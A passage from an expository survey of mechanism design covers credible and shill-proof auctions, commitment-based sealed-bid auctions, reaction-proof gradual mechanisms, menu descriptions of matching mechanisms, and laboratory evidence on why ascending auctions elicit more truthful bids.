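Akbarpour and Li assume that everybody knows the optimal reserve, but it depends on what the item is worth to the seller. If the seller could get 20 for it elsewhere, the optimal reserve in the uniform example would rise from 50 to 60. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, let the seller keep this value private, and find that even the optimal first-price auction is then not credible.

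In their example, two bidders each have a value of 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the seller's cost is 0 or 0.7. A seller with no cost should set a reserve of 1 and accept bids of 1 or 5/3. A seller with a cost of 0.7 should set a reserve of 2. Suppose the seller has no cost and the first bidder offers 5/3. If the seller follows the rules, he earns 5/3 whatever the second bidder does. But he can instead tell the second bidder that the reserve is 2. Half the time the second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the seller accepts the first bidder's offer, so he earns about 1.83 on average. Each bidder has seen a reserve that an honest seller might have set.

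In this small example, a seller could avoid the problem at no cost by always setting a reserve of 2. That solution no longer works when values and costs vary continuously. Banchio and colleagues prove that the seller then has a profitable safe departure from the optimal first-price auction with probability 1. If an earlier bid is high enough, the seller raises the reserve for the last bidder. If all the earlier bidders have declined, he lowers it slightly. The last bidder, who believes the others are still competing, bids more than he would if he knew he was alone.

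Banchio and colleagues extend the result by showing that no static mechanism is both optimal and credible when the seller's cost is private. A credible static mechanism that treats bidders alike and charges only winners has to be a kind of first-price auction, with the same permitted bids whatever the seller's cost. The seller can use his cost only after the bidding, to refuse a top bid that doesn't cover it.

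The ascending auction remains credible. A seller who has heard that the first bidder will pay at least 60 earns more by asking whether the second will beat 60, and letting the two compete, than by treating 60 as his new cost and demanding much more from the second. This is because he can still go back to the first bidder. The optimal descending auction may not be credible, because the seller can secretly lower the reserve for the last bidder. Announcing the reserve publicly makes the optimal first-price auction credible again, so the argument for asking in steps is strongest in informal sales, such as house sales, where no such announcement binds the seller.

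### Shill bids in open auctions

In an open auction everyone can see the bids, so the auctioneer can't misreport them. But the seller can still bid under a false name, which is known as shill bidding. In *Shill-Proof Auctions*, Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden (2024) cite an estimate that nearly 10% of bidders on eBay Motors are shills. They study which auction formats make shilling unprofitable, and in their main results they replace private communication with public bidding.

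They call an auction weakly shill-proof if it has an equilibrium in which the seller never shills. It is strongly shill-proof if, in addition, the seller could not gain by shilling even if he knew every bidder's value.

The ascending auction with an optimal reserve meets only the weak standard. The comparison of 60 with 52.5 assumes that the seller knows nothing about the remaining bidder except that her value is at least 60. If he had learned from an earlier auction that it was 90, he would shill up to 89. The descending auction with an optimal reserve meets the strong standard, because a shill who calls out ends the auction and leaves the seller with his own item. Komo and colleagues prove that this is the only optimal public auction that meets it. In any other format, a shill can at some point show interest without ending the auction, and for some of the real bidders' values, this makes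 them pay more.

The best protection against a well-informed seller therefore requires giving up the simplicity of the ascending format. The ascending auction's weak protection also depends on bidders' values being independent. Komo and colleagues note that values for art may be strongly correlated, in which case auction houses may have good reason to invent bids. High bids from the losers would then suggest that the remaining bidder will pay more too.

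If the designer wants the item always to go to the person who values it most, the auction cannot have a reserve. But an ascending auction that starts at zero is not even weakly shill-proof, as the gain from pushing the price from 30 to 50 shows. Komo and colleagues prove that an efficient public auction can deter shilling across all regular distributions with a given optimal reserve only if it works like a descending auction whenever all values are below that reserve. The Honolulu–Sydney fish auction roughly follows this pattern. It starts at an intermediate price, which rises if anyone bids and falls if nobody does.

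In a second trilemma, an optimal auction can have any two of these properties but not all three: each bidder acts only once, truthful bidding is an ex-post equilibrium, and the auction is weakly shill-proof. Unlike in the first trilemma, the ascending auction is not the only format with the last two. The seller can stop it after enough rounds and hold a sealed second-price auction among the remaining bidders, which can eliminate most of the rounds for some distributions. This protects against shill bidders, but not against an auctioneer who communicates privately with bidders and can exaggerate the second-highest bid in the final stage.

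### Protecting the losers from the auctioneer

Privacy for the winner helps make the ascending auction credible, but privacy for the losers makes it less so. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) keeps Akbarpour and Li's private communication and adds the requirement that the auctioneer not learn how far a losing bidder's value is below the price.

One way to meet it is to ask bidders about lower and lower values until two have said yes, much like Haupt and Hitzig's overdescending-join auction. But the auctioneer then learns the winner's value before he learns the price. If her value is 90, he can charge her 89 and let her assume that a rival's value was 89. With three bidders and values spread evenly from 0 to 100, such lies raise average revenue by about 25.

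Nakamura and Okamoto prove that no fixed series of private questions avoids the problem when there are at least three bidders and three possible values. Suppose two bidders have the highest possible value, 100. The price is 100, and the auctioneer must not be able to tell whether the third bidder's value is 40 or 50. He cannot rule this case out when he asks his first informative question, so he may only ask whether a bidder's value is exactly 100. If she says yes, he can predict all her later answers. He can then question the others first and, if she wins, ask her the questions that go with the highest price she could have paid.

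The conflict arises even under a weaker standard called prior-free credibility, which forbids only safe departures that sometimes raise revenue and never lower it. Raising the price to 70 in the ascending auction would not count as a profitable lie by this standard, because it sometimes loses the sale. Nakamura and Okamoto construct an ascending auction that meets the standard if the seller has to sell. This auction protects the winner but reveals low losing values. They also show that when values are whole numbers starting from zero, a credible auction can guarantee this protection to at most two bidders, however many take part.

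### Commitments that make sealed bids credible

Dynamic auctions take time. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, point out that the number of bidders alone doesn't limit how many rounds an ascending auction can take, while online advertising auctions have to finish before a page loads. They report that major advertising exchanges have switched from second-price to first-price auctions because bidders wanted transparency. Their own auction keeps second-price incentives and needs only two rounds, but it assumes that the auctioneer can't break standard cryptography.

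The code is a commitment scheme. A bidder sends a coded version of her bid, called a commitment, that reveals nothing about the bid. Later she can open the commitment, which reveals the bid and proves that she has not changed it. In the first round, all bidders send commitments and the auctioneer passes them on to everyone. In the second round, the bidders open their commitments and he passes on the bids.

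With commitments alone, the auctioneer can still profit by adding false bids and opening only the useful ones. Suppose there is one real bidder, whose value is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the reserve is 1. An honest auctioneer earns 1, but a dishonest one can commit to a false bid of 2. If the real bid is 2, he opens the false one, and the real bidder wins the tie and pays 2. If the real bid is 1, he leaves the false one unopened, as if the false bidder had lost her connection, and sells for 1. He earns 1.5 on average.

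Ferreira and Weinberg therefore fine anyone who fails to open a commitment, and pay the fine to the winner. With a fine of 1, the auctioneer in the example earns nothing when the real bid is 1, because he loses the sale if he opens the false bid and pays back the whole price if he hides it. His average earnings fall to 1, so he gains nothing from the false bid.

The size of the fine needed depends on how likely very high values are. If f(x)/(1 − F(x)) never falls as x rises, a fine equal to the optimal reserve is enough. The uniform distribution meets this condition, so a fine of 50 would work in the running example. For some distributions where extreme values are more likely, a larger fine can keep the gain from cheating as small as the designer likes, but with several bidders it may not remove the gain entirely.

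For some regular distributions, no fine can make cheating unprofitable. One example is the distribution in which the probability that a value exceeds x is 1/x for every x above 1. With one bidder, an honest auctioneer can earn at most 1 on average. A dishonest one can commit to a series of increasingly large false bids, starting at an enormous one, then reveal those below the real bid and hide the rest. Real bids high enough to make him pay fines are so rare that the fines hardly reduce his average revenue, while the huge prices he occasionally collects raise it without limit. Komo and colleagues mention Essaidi and colleagues (2022) and Chitra and colleagues (2023) among later work that uses extra assumptions, such as cryptographic tools, to get around the original trilemma.

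Even where it works, the two-round auction does not quite combine all three properties, because it has a second round and truthful bidding is only an ex-post equilibrium. For example, a rival could commit to an enormous bid and plan to reveal it unless he sees one particular commitment from another bidder. A bidder facing this rival would do better to send that commitment than to bid truthfully.

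The method also has practical drawbacks. Akbarpour and Li warn that cryptographic checks require shared digital infrastructure, and that bidders have to believe it works as the auctioneer claims. Ferreira and Weinberg's auction also loses the privacy of the ascending format, since every bidder eventually sees every opened bid, including the winner's. Hiding the bids while proving the result correct takes more complex secure computation.

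## The case for collecting full reports at once

In Ferreira and Weinberg's two-round auction, a rival who sees another bidder's commitment can react in a way that makes honest bidding a mistake. Many mechanisms that collect information in steps carry the same risk, because participants can use what they learn along the way against one another. A direct mechanism avoids this risk because nobody learns anything until all the reports are in. Defenders of direct mechanisms can also argue that an authority may be able to explain a direct mechanism better instead of replacing it, and that a designer who insists on simplicity may have to accept worse outcomes.

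### How rivals can use what they see

The second bidder in Wang and Zheng's second-price example takes a risk when he punishes a bid of 90 by replying with 100. If his value is 60, he wins the item at 90 and loses 30. He can threaten the first bidder without that risk by planning to bid 89 if he sees exactly 90, and zero if he sees anything else. If her value is 90 and she bids it, she pays 89 and gains 1. If she bids 89, she pays nothing and gains 90. He loses the auction either way, so the plan costs him nothing. Truthful bidding can therefore be a mistake even against a rival who never acts against his own interests.

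Wang and Zheng worked out exactly when asking in steps has this effect. They study gradual mechanisms, which work like a series of forms. Each form lists categories of private information, such as "my value is above 50" and "my value is 50 or less", and the participant ticks one. The operator may add a message about what others have ticked. The next form subdivides the category the participant ticked last, so anyone who has been truthful so far has exactly one true answer, and nobody can contradict an earlier answer. The forms stop once the operator knows enough to determine the outcome. Bade and Gonczarowski had defined a similar class in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016), in which everyone sees every earlier answer. Wang and Zheng instead let the operator decide what each participant sees.

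Restricting attention to forms loses little generality. A designer can turn any dynamic mechanism with dominant strategies into a gradual one by deleting the moves no one would make in equilibrium and relabelling each remaining move as the set of types that choose it.

Three kinds of change link a gradual mechanism to the direct mechanism for the same choice rule.

- Splitting adds a question whose answer can no longer affect the outcome. After an ascending auction has stopped at 60, for example, the operator might ask the winner whether her value is above 75.
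- Coalescing merges two successive questions to the same participant into one, provided she would have learned nothing about the others in between.
- Illuminating tells a participant more before she answers. It divides one of her information sets into two, so she can now answer differently in each.

Wang and Zheng can convert any gradual mechanism into the direct one through a chain of steps, each of which is a splitting, a coalescing or the undoing of an illumination. Splitting and coalescing leave incentives unchanged, because neither lets anyone respond to something new. If truthful play is dominant in the direct mechanism but not in the gradual one, an illumination must have caused the difference. Their first theorem is that truthful play stays dominant exactly when every illumination in such a chain preserves the other participants' incentives.

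For some choice rules, truthful reporting stops being dominant if participants learn even a little about each other's reports. One example is a second-price auction with two bidders, each with a value of 1 or 2, in which the seller breaks ties at random. Suppose the first bidder has value 2, and the second sees her bid and plans to match it. If she bids 2, they tie at a price of 2 and she gains nothing, but if she bids 1, they tie at a price of 1 and she has an even chance of gaining 1. The same happens with the roles reversed, so truthful bidding is dominant only if neither bidder learns anything about the other's bid.

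### Which disclosures are safe

Checking a whole chain of changes is laborious, so Wang and Zheng also offer a test that looks only at the moments when one participant can react to another. Suppose that after a given answer, participant i could next find herself in either of two information sets, depending on what participant j has reported. Hold everyone else's plans fixed. Write θ¹ for a combination of reports that passes through one of these sets, and θ² for a combination that passes through the other. The mechanism is reaction-proof if, in every such case,

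f(θ¹) is at least as good as f(θ²) for a participant j whose true type is θⱼ¹.

Agent i's reports may differ between θ¹ and θ², so the test covers any reaction she might have. If the choice rule is strategy-proof, truthful play is a dominant strategy exactly when the gradual mechanism is reaction-proof.

A vote among candidates A, B, C, D and E shows how the test works. Each of four voters ranks the candidates either in that order or in reverse, and reports either A or E as her favorite. If all four report A, candidate A wins, and each report of E moves the win one candidate closer to E. Voter 3 sees voter 1's report, and no other voter sees any reports. Suppose voter 1 likes A best, and voters 2 and 4 both report A. If voter 1 is truthful, the winner is A or B, depending on voter 3. If she lies, the winner is B or C. Voter 3 therefore can't make her regret being truthful, and the same holds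 whatever voters 2 and 4 report.

Voter 1 still has to consider those reports case by case. If she considered all the cases together, she could get D by telling the truth and B by lying, so truthful voting is not obviously dominant. Like Li's standard, reaction-proofness compares worst results with best ones, but it allows only the reacting participant's behaviour to vary.

A stricter version, strong reaction-proofness, is easier to check. It requires that whenever i can react to j, j no longer cares what happens next in at least one of the two situations. Wang and Zheng use this condition to determine how much an ascending auction can reveal. In their model, prices and values are whole numbers, and a bidder stays if his value is above the current price. If all the remaining bidders leave at the same price, one of them is chosen at random to win and pays that price.

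The auctioneer can safely publish everything that happened at earlier prices, because a bidder who left at one of them has already lost and no rival can reward him for leaving. But revealing decisions at the current price as bidders make them can reward a bidder for leaving too early. Suppose three bidders remain at 50. The first to decide has value 60, and the second leaves. The third watches the first bidder, planning to leave if he leaves and to stay up to 60 if he stays. If the first bidder leaves, all three have left, and he has a one-in-three chance of buying at 50 and gaining 10. If he stays, as he should, he gains nothing.

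This threat works only while someone who leaves at the current price could still win the draw. Once two bidders have stayed at 50, the price is certain to rise, and anyone who leaves at 50 gets nothing. Wang and Zheng therefore propose an "open-by-two" auction. Bidders decide in a fixed order at each price and see everything that happened at earlier prices. They also see all decisions at the current price once at least two bidders have stayed. Until then, they know only that fewer than two have. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in this auction, but it would no longer be one if the auctioneer released any more information.

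Mackenzie and Zhou (2022) had already used a condition called reaction-proofness for their menu mechanisms, in which participants pick from successive menus. As Wang and Zheng describe it, one participant may react to another only if the other's assignment is already settled. Together with further conditions, this makes truthful choice dominant even from points that a participant could reach only by making a mistake earlier. Wang and Zheng's guarantee does not cover such points, but their test is necessary as well as sufficient, and it also applies when people care about what others receive. For instance, it shows why truthful answers are dominant in Chew and Wang's three-stage version of top trading cycles. A participant there can affect others' later decisions only by leaving the market, and once she has left, those decisions cannot make her worse off.

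Asking participants in sequence can cause trouble even when rivals are not spiteful. In *Sequential Preference Revelation in Incomplete Information Settings* (2021), James Schummer and Rodrigo Velez showed that sequential reporting can create equilibria in which someone strictly gains by misreporting, even though the choice rule is strategy-proof. This can happen when a participant expects her honest report to give a later participant a false impression of other people's preferences. The problem arises only when participants are uncertain about each other's preferences.

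### Settling for less than a dominant strategy

Supporters of dynamic mechanisms can reply that dominance is too strict a standard, because it requires truthful play to be best even against plans that hardly anybody would make. Nagel and Saitto make this argument in *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (2025). They cite experiments in which people played better after seeing more of what others had done, even though the disclosure meant that truthful play was no longer dominant. They also prove that disclosure lets people recognise more mistakes without contingent reasoning. But enough disclosure always removes ordinary dominance and leaves only an ex-post equilibrium, unless truthful play would be obviously dominant with every move public.

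An ex-post equilibrium can be a poor guide to behaviour. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a dollar, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. In one equilibrium, the first player demands the whole dollar and the second accepts any offer. But a player offered nothing loses nothing by refusing, and if the second player does refuse, demanding the whole dollar was a mistake.

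Nagel and Saitto's intermediate standard excludes this game. A mechanism is as-if dominant strategy if it meets two conditions. First, each participant must have a strategy that would be dominant if the others could act only on their own private information, not on what they see during play. Second, any combination of such strategies must be an ex-post equilibrium. To a participant who doesn't consider that others might react, this strategy looks dominant. A participant who does consider it has no reason to depart from the strategy as long as the others follow theirs.

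They apply the standard to online auctions, where bidders visit the site at different times. An ascending auction would be simpler to play, but all the bidders would have to be present at the same time. Suppose bids of 40 and 90 have already come in when a bidder with value 60 arrives. If the site shows him the 90, any bid below 90 loses, so he has no reason to prefer 60 to 89 or to zero, and the 90 bidder can't count on him to bid his value. If the site shows only the 40, he has a reason to bid 60, because he might miss a bargain by bidding less or win at a loss by bidding more.

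A bidder may learn whether an earlier bid reached a certain amount only once the final price is sure to be at least that amount. The site can therefore publish the reserve price, every losing bid, and who bid when, but must hide the leading bid. Nagel and Saitto show that this is eBay's default format and that no as-if dominant auction of this type can disclose more. Under ordinary dominance, the site could reveal only the reserve price. They also find that extra disclosure would tempt sellers to place shill bids. Sellers gain nothing from shilling if the leading bid stays hidden, values are independent draws from a regular distribution, the reserve is optimal, and honest bidders each visit once, at different times.

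Step-by-step versions of deferred acceptance and top trading cycles also meet the standard, although truthful play is not a dominant strategy in either. Participants who reason further can also reach truthful play by repeatedly ruling out dominated strategies, first their own and then other people's.

The reply is persuasive for a family that applies to schools once and has nothing to gain from planning elaborate reactions to strangers, but it is weaker when the same firms meet repeatedly. Nagel and Saitto warn that in markets such as government procurement, sophisticated bidders could use the extra information to collude, and they recommend their standard mainly for people who interact only occasionally.

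### Describing a direct mechanism as a choice from a menu

If participants misreport because they can't see that honesty is safe, the authority could explain the mechanism differently without changing it. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, by Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, proposes describing a mechanism to one applicant at a time. The description first uses only the other applicants' reports to work out her menu, the set of schools she could get. It then assigns her the school on the menu that she ranked highest. Her ranking can't change the menu, and an honest ranking gets her the school she most prefers on it, so she can't gain by misreporting. Peter Hammond proved in 1979 that every strategy-proof rule works this way, whether or not its usual description shows it.

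Serial dictatorship needs no new description, because an applicant already picks from whatever is left. For top trading cycles, the operator can first remove every closed loop of pointing that doesn't include the applicant, and whatever remains is her menu. The order of removing loops doesn't affect the result, so this is the usual procedure with her turn delayed as long as possible.

Deferred acceptance was harder, and the paper gives what its authors believe is the first direct description of the menu. To find an applicant's menu, the operator leaves her out and runs the procedure with the schools proposing to the remaining applicants. Her menu is every school that ends up with a free place or with someone who has lower priority than she does.

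This changes the interpretation of the three-school example that showed why deferred acceptance is not obviously strategy-proof. School X gives priority in the order 1, 2, 3, school Y in the order 2, 3, 1, and school Z in the order 3, 1, 2. Applicant 1 ranks the schools Y, X, Z and might face either of two situations.

| Rankings of the others | Result without applicant 1 | Her menu | Her school if truthful | Her school if she reports Z, Y, X |
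|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: Z, Y, X; 3: Y, X, Z | Y takes 3, Z takes 2, X is empty | X, Z | X | Z |
| 2: X, Z, Y; 3: X, Z, Y | X takes 2, Z takes 3, Y is empty | X, Y | Y | Y |

Before, the applicant had to compare the worst result of honesty, school X, with the best result of lying, school Y. The table shows that these results come from different menus, and that honesty gets her the school she prefers on either menu. A menu description presents the mechanism as a single choice to the applicant who receives it, which meets even Pycia and Troyan's strictest standard.

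This description of deferred acceptance can't also serve as a quick proof that the usual one is strategy-proof. The usual procedure goes down applicants' lists from the top and keeps track of one tentative matching. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas prove that a procedure needs far more memory if it also goes down the lists in order but finds one applicant's menu along the way and then completes the matching. With n applicants and n schools, the memory needed grows at least in proportion to n², which is almost as much as storing all the applicants' rankings. It grows roughly in proportion to n for top trading cycles, as it does for the usual version of deferred acceptance.

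Menu descriptions also make it harder to see why two applicants never end up with the same place. Each applicant learns how the operator determines her own place, but she has to trust that the separate calculations won't assign it to someone else too.

### Testing the descriptions

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, tested whether better descriptions of the mechanism help participants. They recruited 287 people at a Cornell laboratory and 255 online. Each participant competed with three computerised players for four prizes worth different amounts of money. The mechanism was always deferred acceptance with sealed rankings, and only the explanation and accompanying training varied.

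One group learned the usual procedure, and another learned the full menu procedure, including how to calculate the menu. A third group learned only that the computer would work out a set of obtainable prizes without using their ranking, then give them the one they had ranked highest. A fourth read a plain-language version of the textbook definition of strategy-proofness, and the fifth learned almost nothing about the mechanism. Nobody received advice on how to rank. All participants then played ten rounds for money and took an 18-question test on strategy-proofness.

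| Description | Average test score | Rankings in true order |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| Usual procedure | 56% | 56% |
| Full menu procedure | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition | 62% | 53% |
| Short menu description | 71% | 59% |

Knowing how the mechanism works did little to help people see that honesty was safe. After training on the usual procedure, 76% of participants calculated a complete outcome correctly on their first attempt, yet they scored about the same on the test as people who had learned almost nothing. More than half of them got all five practical questions wrong, which means they believed, for example, that they should take the priorities into account when ranking. The full menu procedure was harder to learn. Only 44% completed the equivalent task on their first attempt, and the extra detail seems to have made it harder to see the point that is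 clear in the short version.

The short menu description clearly improved understanding but had much less effect on behaviour. The share of truthful rankings was only three percentage points higher than with the usual procedure, a difference no larger than the standard error of either figure. Even with the best description, about two in five rankings were not truthful.

Gonczarowski and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Participants who scored above 75% on the test ranked truthfully 83% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. Of those given the short menu description, 43% scored above 75%, compared with 5% of those given almost no information. If understanding caused the whole difference in behaviour, this 38-point gap in understanding should produce a gap in truthful ranking of at most about 14 points. The actual gap was 11 points. But people who understood the mechanism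 may also have differed in other ways, and the researchers did not preregister the comparison. The short description also helped online participants less, and they had lower scores on average, so it could do less for the applicants who most need help.

Gonczarowski and colleagues cite some further evidence that better explanations help. Katuščák and Kittsteiner found that people ranked more truthfully when top trading cycles was described to them through menus, especially people with higher cognitive ability scores. Gonczarowski and colleagues also note that explicit advice to rank truthfully generally works, though never completely.

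Supporters of dynamic mechanisms can fairly say that the description didn't solve the problem, since 41% of rankings were out of order. They can add that it relies on trust, because an applicant has no way to check that her ranking can't affect her menu. If she picked from an actual menu, she could at least see what was on it. The experiment doesn't show which approach works better, because no group played a step-by-step version. But it weakens the argument that direct mechanisms are inherently too hard to understand, since a short change of wording raised understanding considerably.

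### What simplicity can cost the designer

The remaining argument for tolerating complicated mechanisms is that they may serve the designer's goals better. In *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?*, Jiangtao Li and Dworczak (2024) point out that a designer who can't predict how people will play a complicated mechanism may still prefer every possible result to what the best simple mechanism delivers. They call a mechanism simple if participants can identify their best strategy with the reasoning ability the designer assumes they have. In their main application, participants avoid a strategy only if another is obviously better in the sense Shengwu Li used to define obvious strategy-proofness.

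Their example is a trading platform with two traders, either of whom can buy or sell one unit of an asset. With their figures multiplied by three, trader A values the asset at 0 or 2, and trader B values it at 1 or 3. The value pairs (0, 1) and (2, 3) each have a probability of 2/5, and the other two pairs each have a probability of 1/10. The platform collects a fee of 1 from the buyer whenever a trade takes place. The most profitable obviously strategy-proof mechanism has two steps.

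1. The platform asks A whether she will sell at 0. If she agrees, B buys.
2. If she refuses, it asks B whether he will sell at 1. If he agrees, A buys, and otherwise there is no trade.

Trader A sells if her value is 0, and trader B sells if his value is 1 and A has refused. Only the pair (2, 3) produces no trade, so the platform earns 0.6 on average. It could add a third step and, if B has refused, ask A whether she will sell at 2. The pair (2, 3) would then trade as well.

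The extra step makes A's first decision harder if her value is 0. If she sells at once, she gets zero. If she refuses, B may sell to her, and she pays 2, including the fee, for something worthless to her. But if B also refuses, she can sell at 2, so comparing best and worst cases doesn't tell her what to do. Whatever she decides, a trade will take place and the platform will earn its fee of 1. Li and Dworczak say the three-step mechanism strongly dominates the best simple one, because the designer does better however confused participants resolve their confusion.

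The platform had to give up a profitable trade between one pair of types to give a different type of trader A an easy choice. Li and Dworczak show that such losses are common. If making a mechanism simple for additional types can force the designer to change the outcomes for existing ones, then for some objectives a complex mechanism strongly dominates the best simple one. In their voting example, two voters choose among three alternatives, and the designer wants to make the worse-off voter as well off as possible. The best obviously strategy-proof mechanism lets one voter decide alone, but a mechanism in which both voters influence the result strongly dominates it.

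The argument supports direct mechanisms only indirectly, because the better mechanism in the trading example also asks questions in steps, with one more step than the simple version. The example shows that failing Li's standard does not by itself disqualify a mechanism, but it gives no reason to prefer sealed reports to questions in sequence.

One important exception favors simple dynamic mechanisms. Li and Dworczak prove that in the sale of a single item, no complex mechanism strongly dominates the best obviously strategy-proof one. When bidders have independent values from the same regular distribution, that mechanism is the ascending auction with a suitable reserve. A seller can still do better in a weaker sense by letting bidders jump ahead of the current price. Suppose the price is 30 and a bidder with value 90 calls out 80. She might win and gain 10, while waiting could in the worst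 case bring her nothing, so comparing best and worst results doesn't rule out the jump. The seller earns the same as before if nobody jumps, and earns more if she jumps and pays at least 80 for an item she could have had for 60.

The seller's extra revenue here comes entirely from the bidder's mistake. The trading platform's extra profit doesn't depend on a mistake, but a confused trader can still lose by making one. If trader A's value is 0, there is a 4/5 chance that B's value is 1, so she would lose 1.2 on average by refusing the first offer. A school authority exists to serve applicants, so it can't ignore the harm their confusion does them, as a platform that cares only about fees could.

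## Auction experiments: the order of moves or the way the choice is shown

Since the 1980s, experimenters have repeatedly found that people bid closer to their values in ascending auctions than in sealed second-price auctions. This is some of the best evidence that asking bidders in steps makes the right choice easier to see. But the two formats differ in several ways, since bidders in an ascending auction decide while it is running, watch the price rise, and usually see rivals leave. If the display accounts for most of the improvement, a designer could keep sealed bids and change only what appears on the screen.

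### Why people go on bidding too much

Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, ran second-price and ascending auctions in a laboratory. Each bidder knew exactly what the item was worth to them, but a high value for one bidder made high values for the others more likely. In the second-price auctions, prices stayed above the level truthful bidding would have produced. The theory fitted the ascending auctions much better. The researchers attributed the difference to the information bidders receive in each format, which helps them eliminate errors.

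Overbidding is also common when values are independent. In the second-price auctions in *Bidder Behaviour in First-, Second- and Third-Price Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1993), 62% of bids were above the bidder's value, 30% were within five cents of it and 8% were below.

A bidder in a sealed auction rarely loses money by bidding above her value. Suppose a bidder with value 60 always bids 70 against two rivals who bid their values, which are spread evenly from 0 to 100. In 36% of auctions both rivals bid less than 60, and she wins at the same profit as with a truthful bid. She wins at a loss only when the higher rival bid falls between 60 and 70, which happens in 13% of auctions. Nearly three quarters of her wins are therefore profitable, and she cannot tell from them that she bid too much. An ascending auction is more instructive, according to the online teaching handbook EconPort, because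 a bidder who stays in above her value loses money whenever she wins, and she can foresee the loss by comparing the current price with her value.

### Li's comparison of the two formats

The 1987 experiment compared the formats with only two groups of bidders in each. Li's 2017 paper repeated the comparison with 18 groups of four in each, a total of 144 students at Ohio State University.

Subjects bid in groups of four for a money prize. Each subject's value for the prize was a draw between $10 and $110, shared by the whole group, plus a private adjustment between $0 and $20. Subjects knew their own total but not its two parts. They played ten rounds of one format with the same group and saw all the bids after each round. The instructions gave no advice on how to bid. Bidders in the sealed-bid auction had 90 seconds to choose a bid. Bidders in the ascending auction watched a price clock,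 could leave at any point and saw how many rivals remained.

Some subjects might have seen one format before, so Li added ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant with a random mark-up of up to $3, which subjects learned only afterwards. In the sealed version, the highest bidder won only if her bid exceeded the next one by more than the mark-up, and she paid the second-highest bid plus the mark-up. In the clock version, the price rose by the mark-up after the last rival left, and the last remaining bidder had to stay in to win. Truthful play was still dominant in both versions, and obviously dominant in the clock version.

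The table gives the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. The gap would be zero if everyone bid truthfully.

| Auction | Rounds | Sealed | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| With mark-up | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| With mark-up | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

The typical error in the early sealed auctions was twice the profit of about $4 that the winner would earn on average under truthful bidding. Errors in the standard sealed auction shrank with practice, but the difference between the formats remained statistically significant in every block of rounds.

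Several established models of imperfect reasoning can't explain the difference, because they predict truthful bidding in any strategy-proof auction. Models in which people make random errors, and make an error more often when it loses them less money, predict larger errors on the clock, but Li found smaller ones. Obvious strategy-proofness, which requires the worst result of truthful play to be at least as good as the best result of departing from it, does predict smaller errors on the clock. However, Li's two formats also differed in what bidders saw, so the comparison cannot show that obviousness was the cause.

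### Separating the display from the live decisions

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022), in *Obviousness around the clock*, repeated Li's experiment in Berlin and added three formats that lie between the original two. They reused Li's random draws and screens, translated the original instructions, and replaced dollars with euros.

In the new "passive clock" formats, everyone submits a sealed bid and can then only watch as a clock rises on the screen and removes each bidder at the price they named. In the "live clock" formats, bidders decide when to drop out as the price rises. Each format has one version that shows how many rivals are left and one that hides it.

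| Format | When bidders decide | Rivals' exits | Obviously strategy-proof | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid, no clock | In advance | No clock to show them | No | 72 |
| Passive clock | In advance | Hidden | No | 68 |
| Passive clock | In advance | Shown | No | 72 |
| Live clock | As the price rises | Hidden | Yes | 64 |
| Live clock | As the price rises | Shown | Yes | 64 |

A passive clock looks much like a live one but does not make truthful bidding obviously dominant. Bidders still commit to a bid before learning anything about their rivals' bids, so they need the same contingent reasoning as in any sealed second-price auction.

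The results from the plain sealed auction and the live clock with visible exits closely matched Li's. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch then split the difference between the two formats into parts, measured by the average distance between losing bids and values after the first three rounds.

- Adding a passive clock with hidden exits to the sealed auction removed about 50% of the difference.
- Letting people bid live on that clock removed another 12%, which was not statistically significant.
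- Showing rivals' exits on the live clock removed the remaining share, almost 40%.

Live bidding contributed least, although it is the only one of these changes that makes the auction obviously strategy-proof. The passive clock also changed the kind of mistake people made. In the plain sealed auction, about 40% of bids eventually exceeded the bidder's value by more than €1, while the figure stayed below 20% in each of the other four formats.

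The low figure for live bidding depends partly on the order in which the changes are made. Showing exits on the passive clock before adding live decisions removed 25% of the original difference, although a separate test found no significant effect of exits on that clock. Live bidding then accounts for the last quarter or so, about twice its share when exits are hidden. Its effect was also more robust with exits shown, since it took a two-round allowance for passive bidders seeing the clock later to explain most of the advantage, whereas the actual one-round delay explained all of it with exits hidden. Live decisions therefore seem to help more when bidders can also see rivals leaving.

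Under both Li's theory and ordinary dominance, exits should not affect bidding, because a bidder who knows her own value has nothing to learn from them. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch call the effect puzzling. In the same data, they found that people on the live clock bid more accurately if a rival in the previous auction had left within €2 of their own value. They found no such pattern when exits were hidden or when bidders only watched. This is a clue to how people learn, but the researchers looked for it only after seeing the main results.

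In the first round, however, average errors were €12 to €15 in the three sealed formats and €6 to €10 in the two live ones, a highly significant difference. Sealed bidders had not yet seen a clock run, so its display could not have helped them. By the second round, bidders with a passive clock were already doing better than live bidders had done in the first, but that improvement would not help someone who bids only once.

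Familiarity might explain live bidding's early advantage, since most people have seen an ascending auction. In the unfamiliar auctions with a mark-up, live bidding had no advantage even in the first round. But that test is not decisive, because everyone had already played ten standard auctions and many had watched a clock throughout.

The researchers also fitted models of how people choose a bid. After the first few rounds, behaviour in every format with a clock best fitted a model in which people go up the prices one at a time and decide at each whether to continue. The plain sealed auction was the only format where a model of people weighing all possible bids at once fitted better. Watching a clock seems to have taught people to think in steps, even when they had to submit a single number.

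### Comparing a bid only with its neighbours

Zhang suggests that thinking in steps might help because a person may be able to recognise the best bid by comparing each bid with only the next one up and the next one down, rather than with every alternative.

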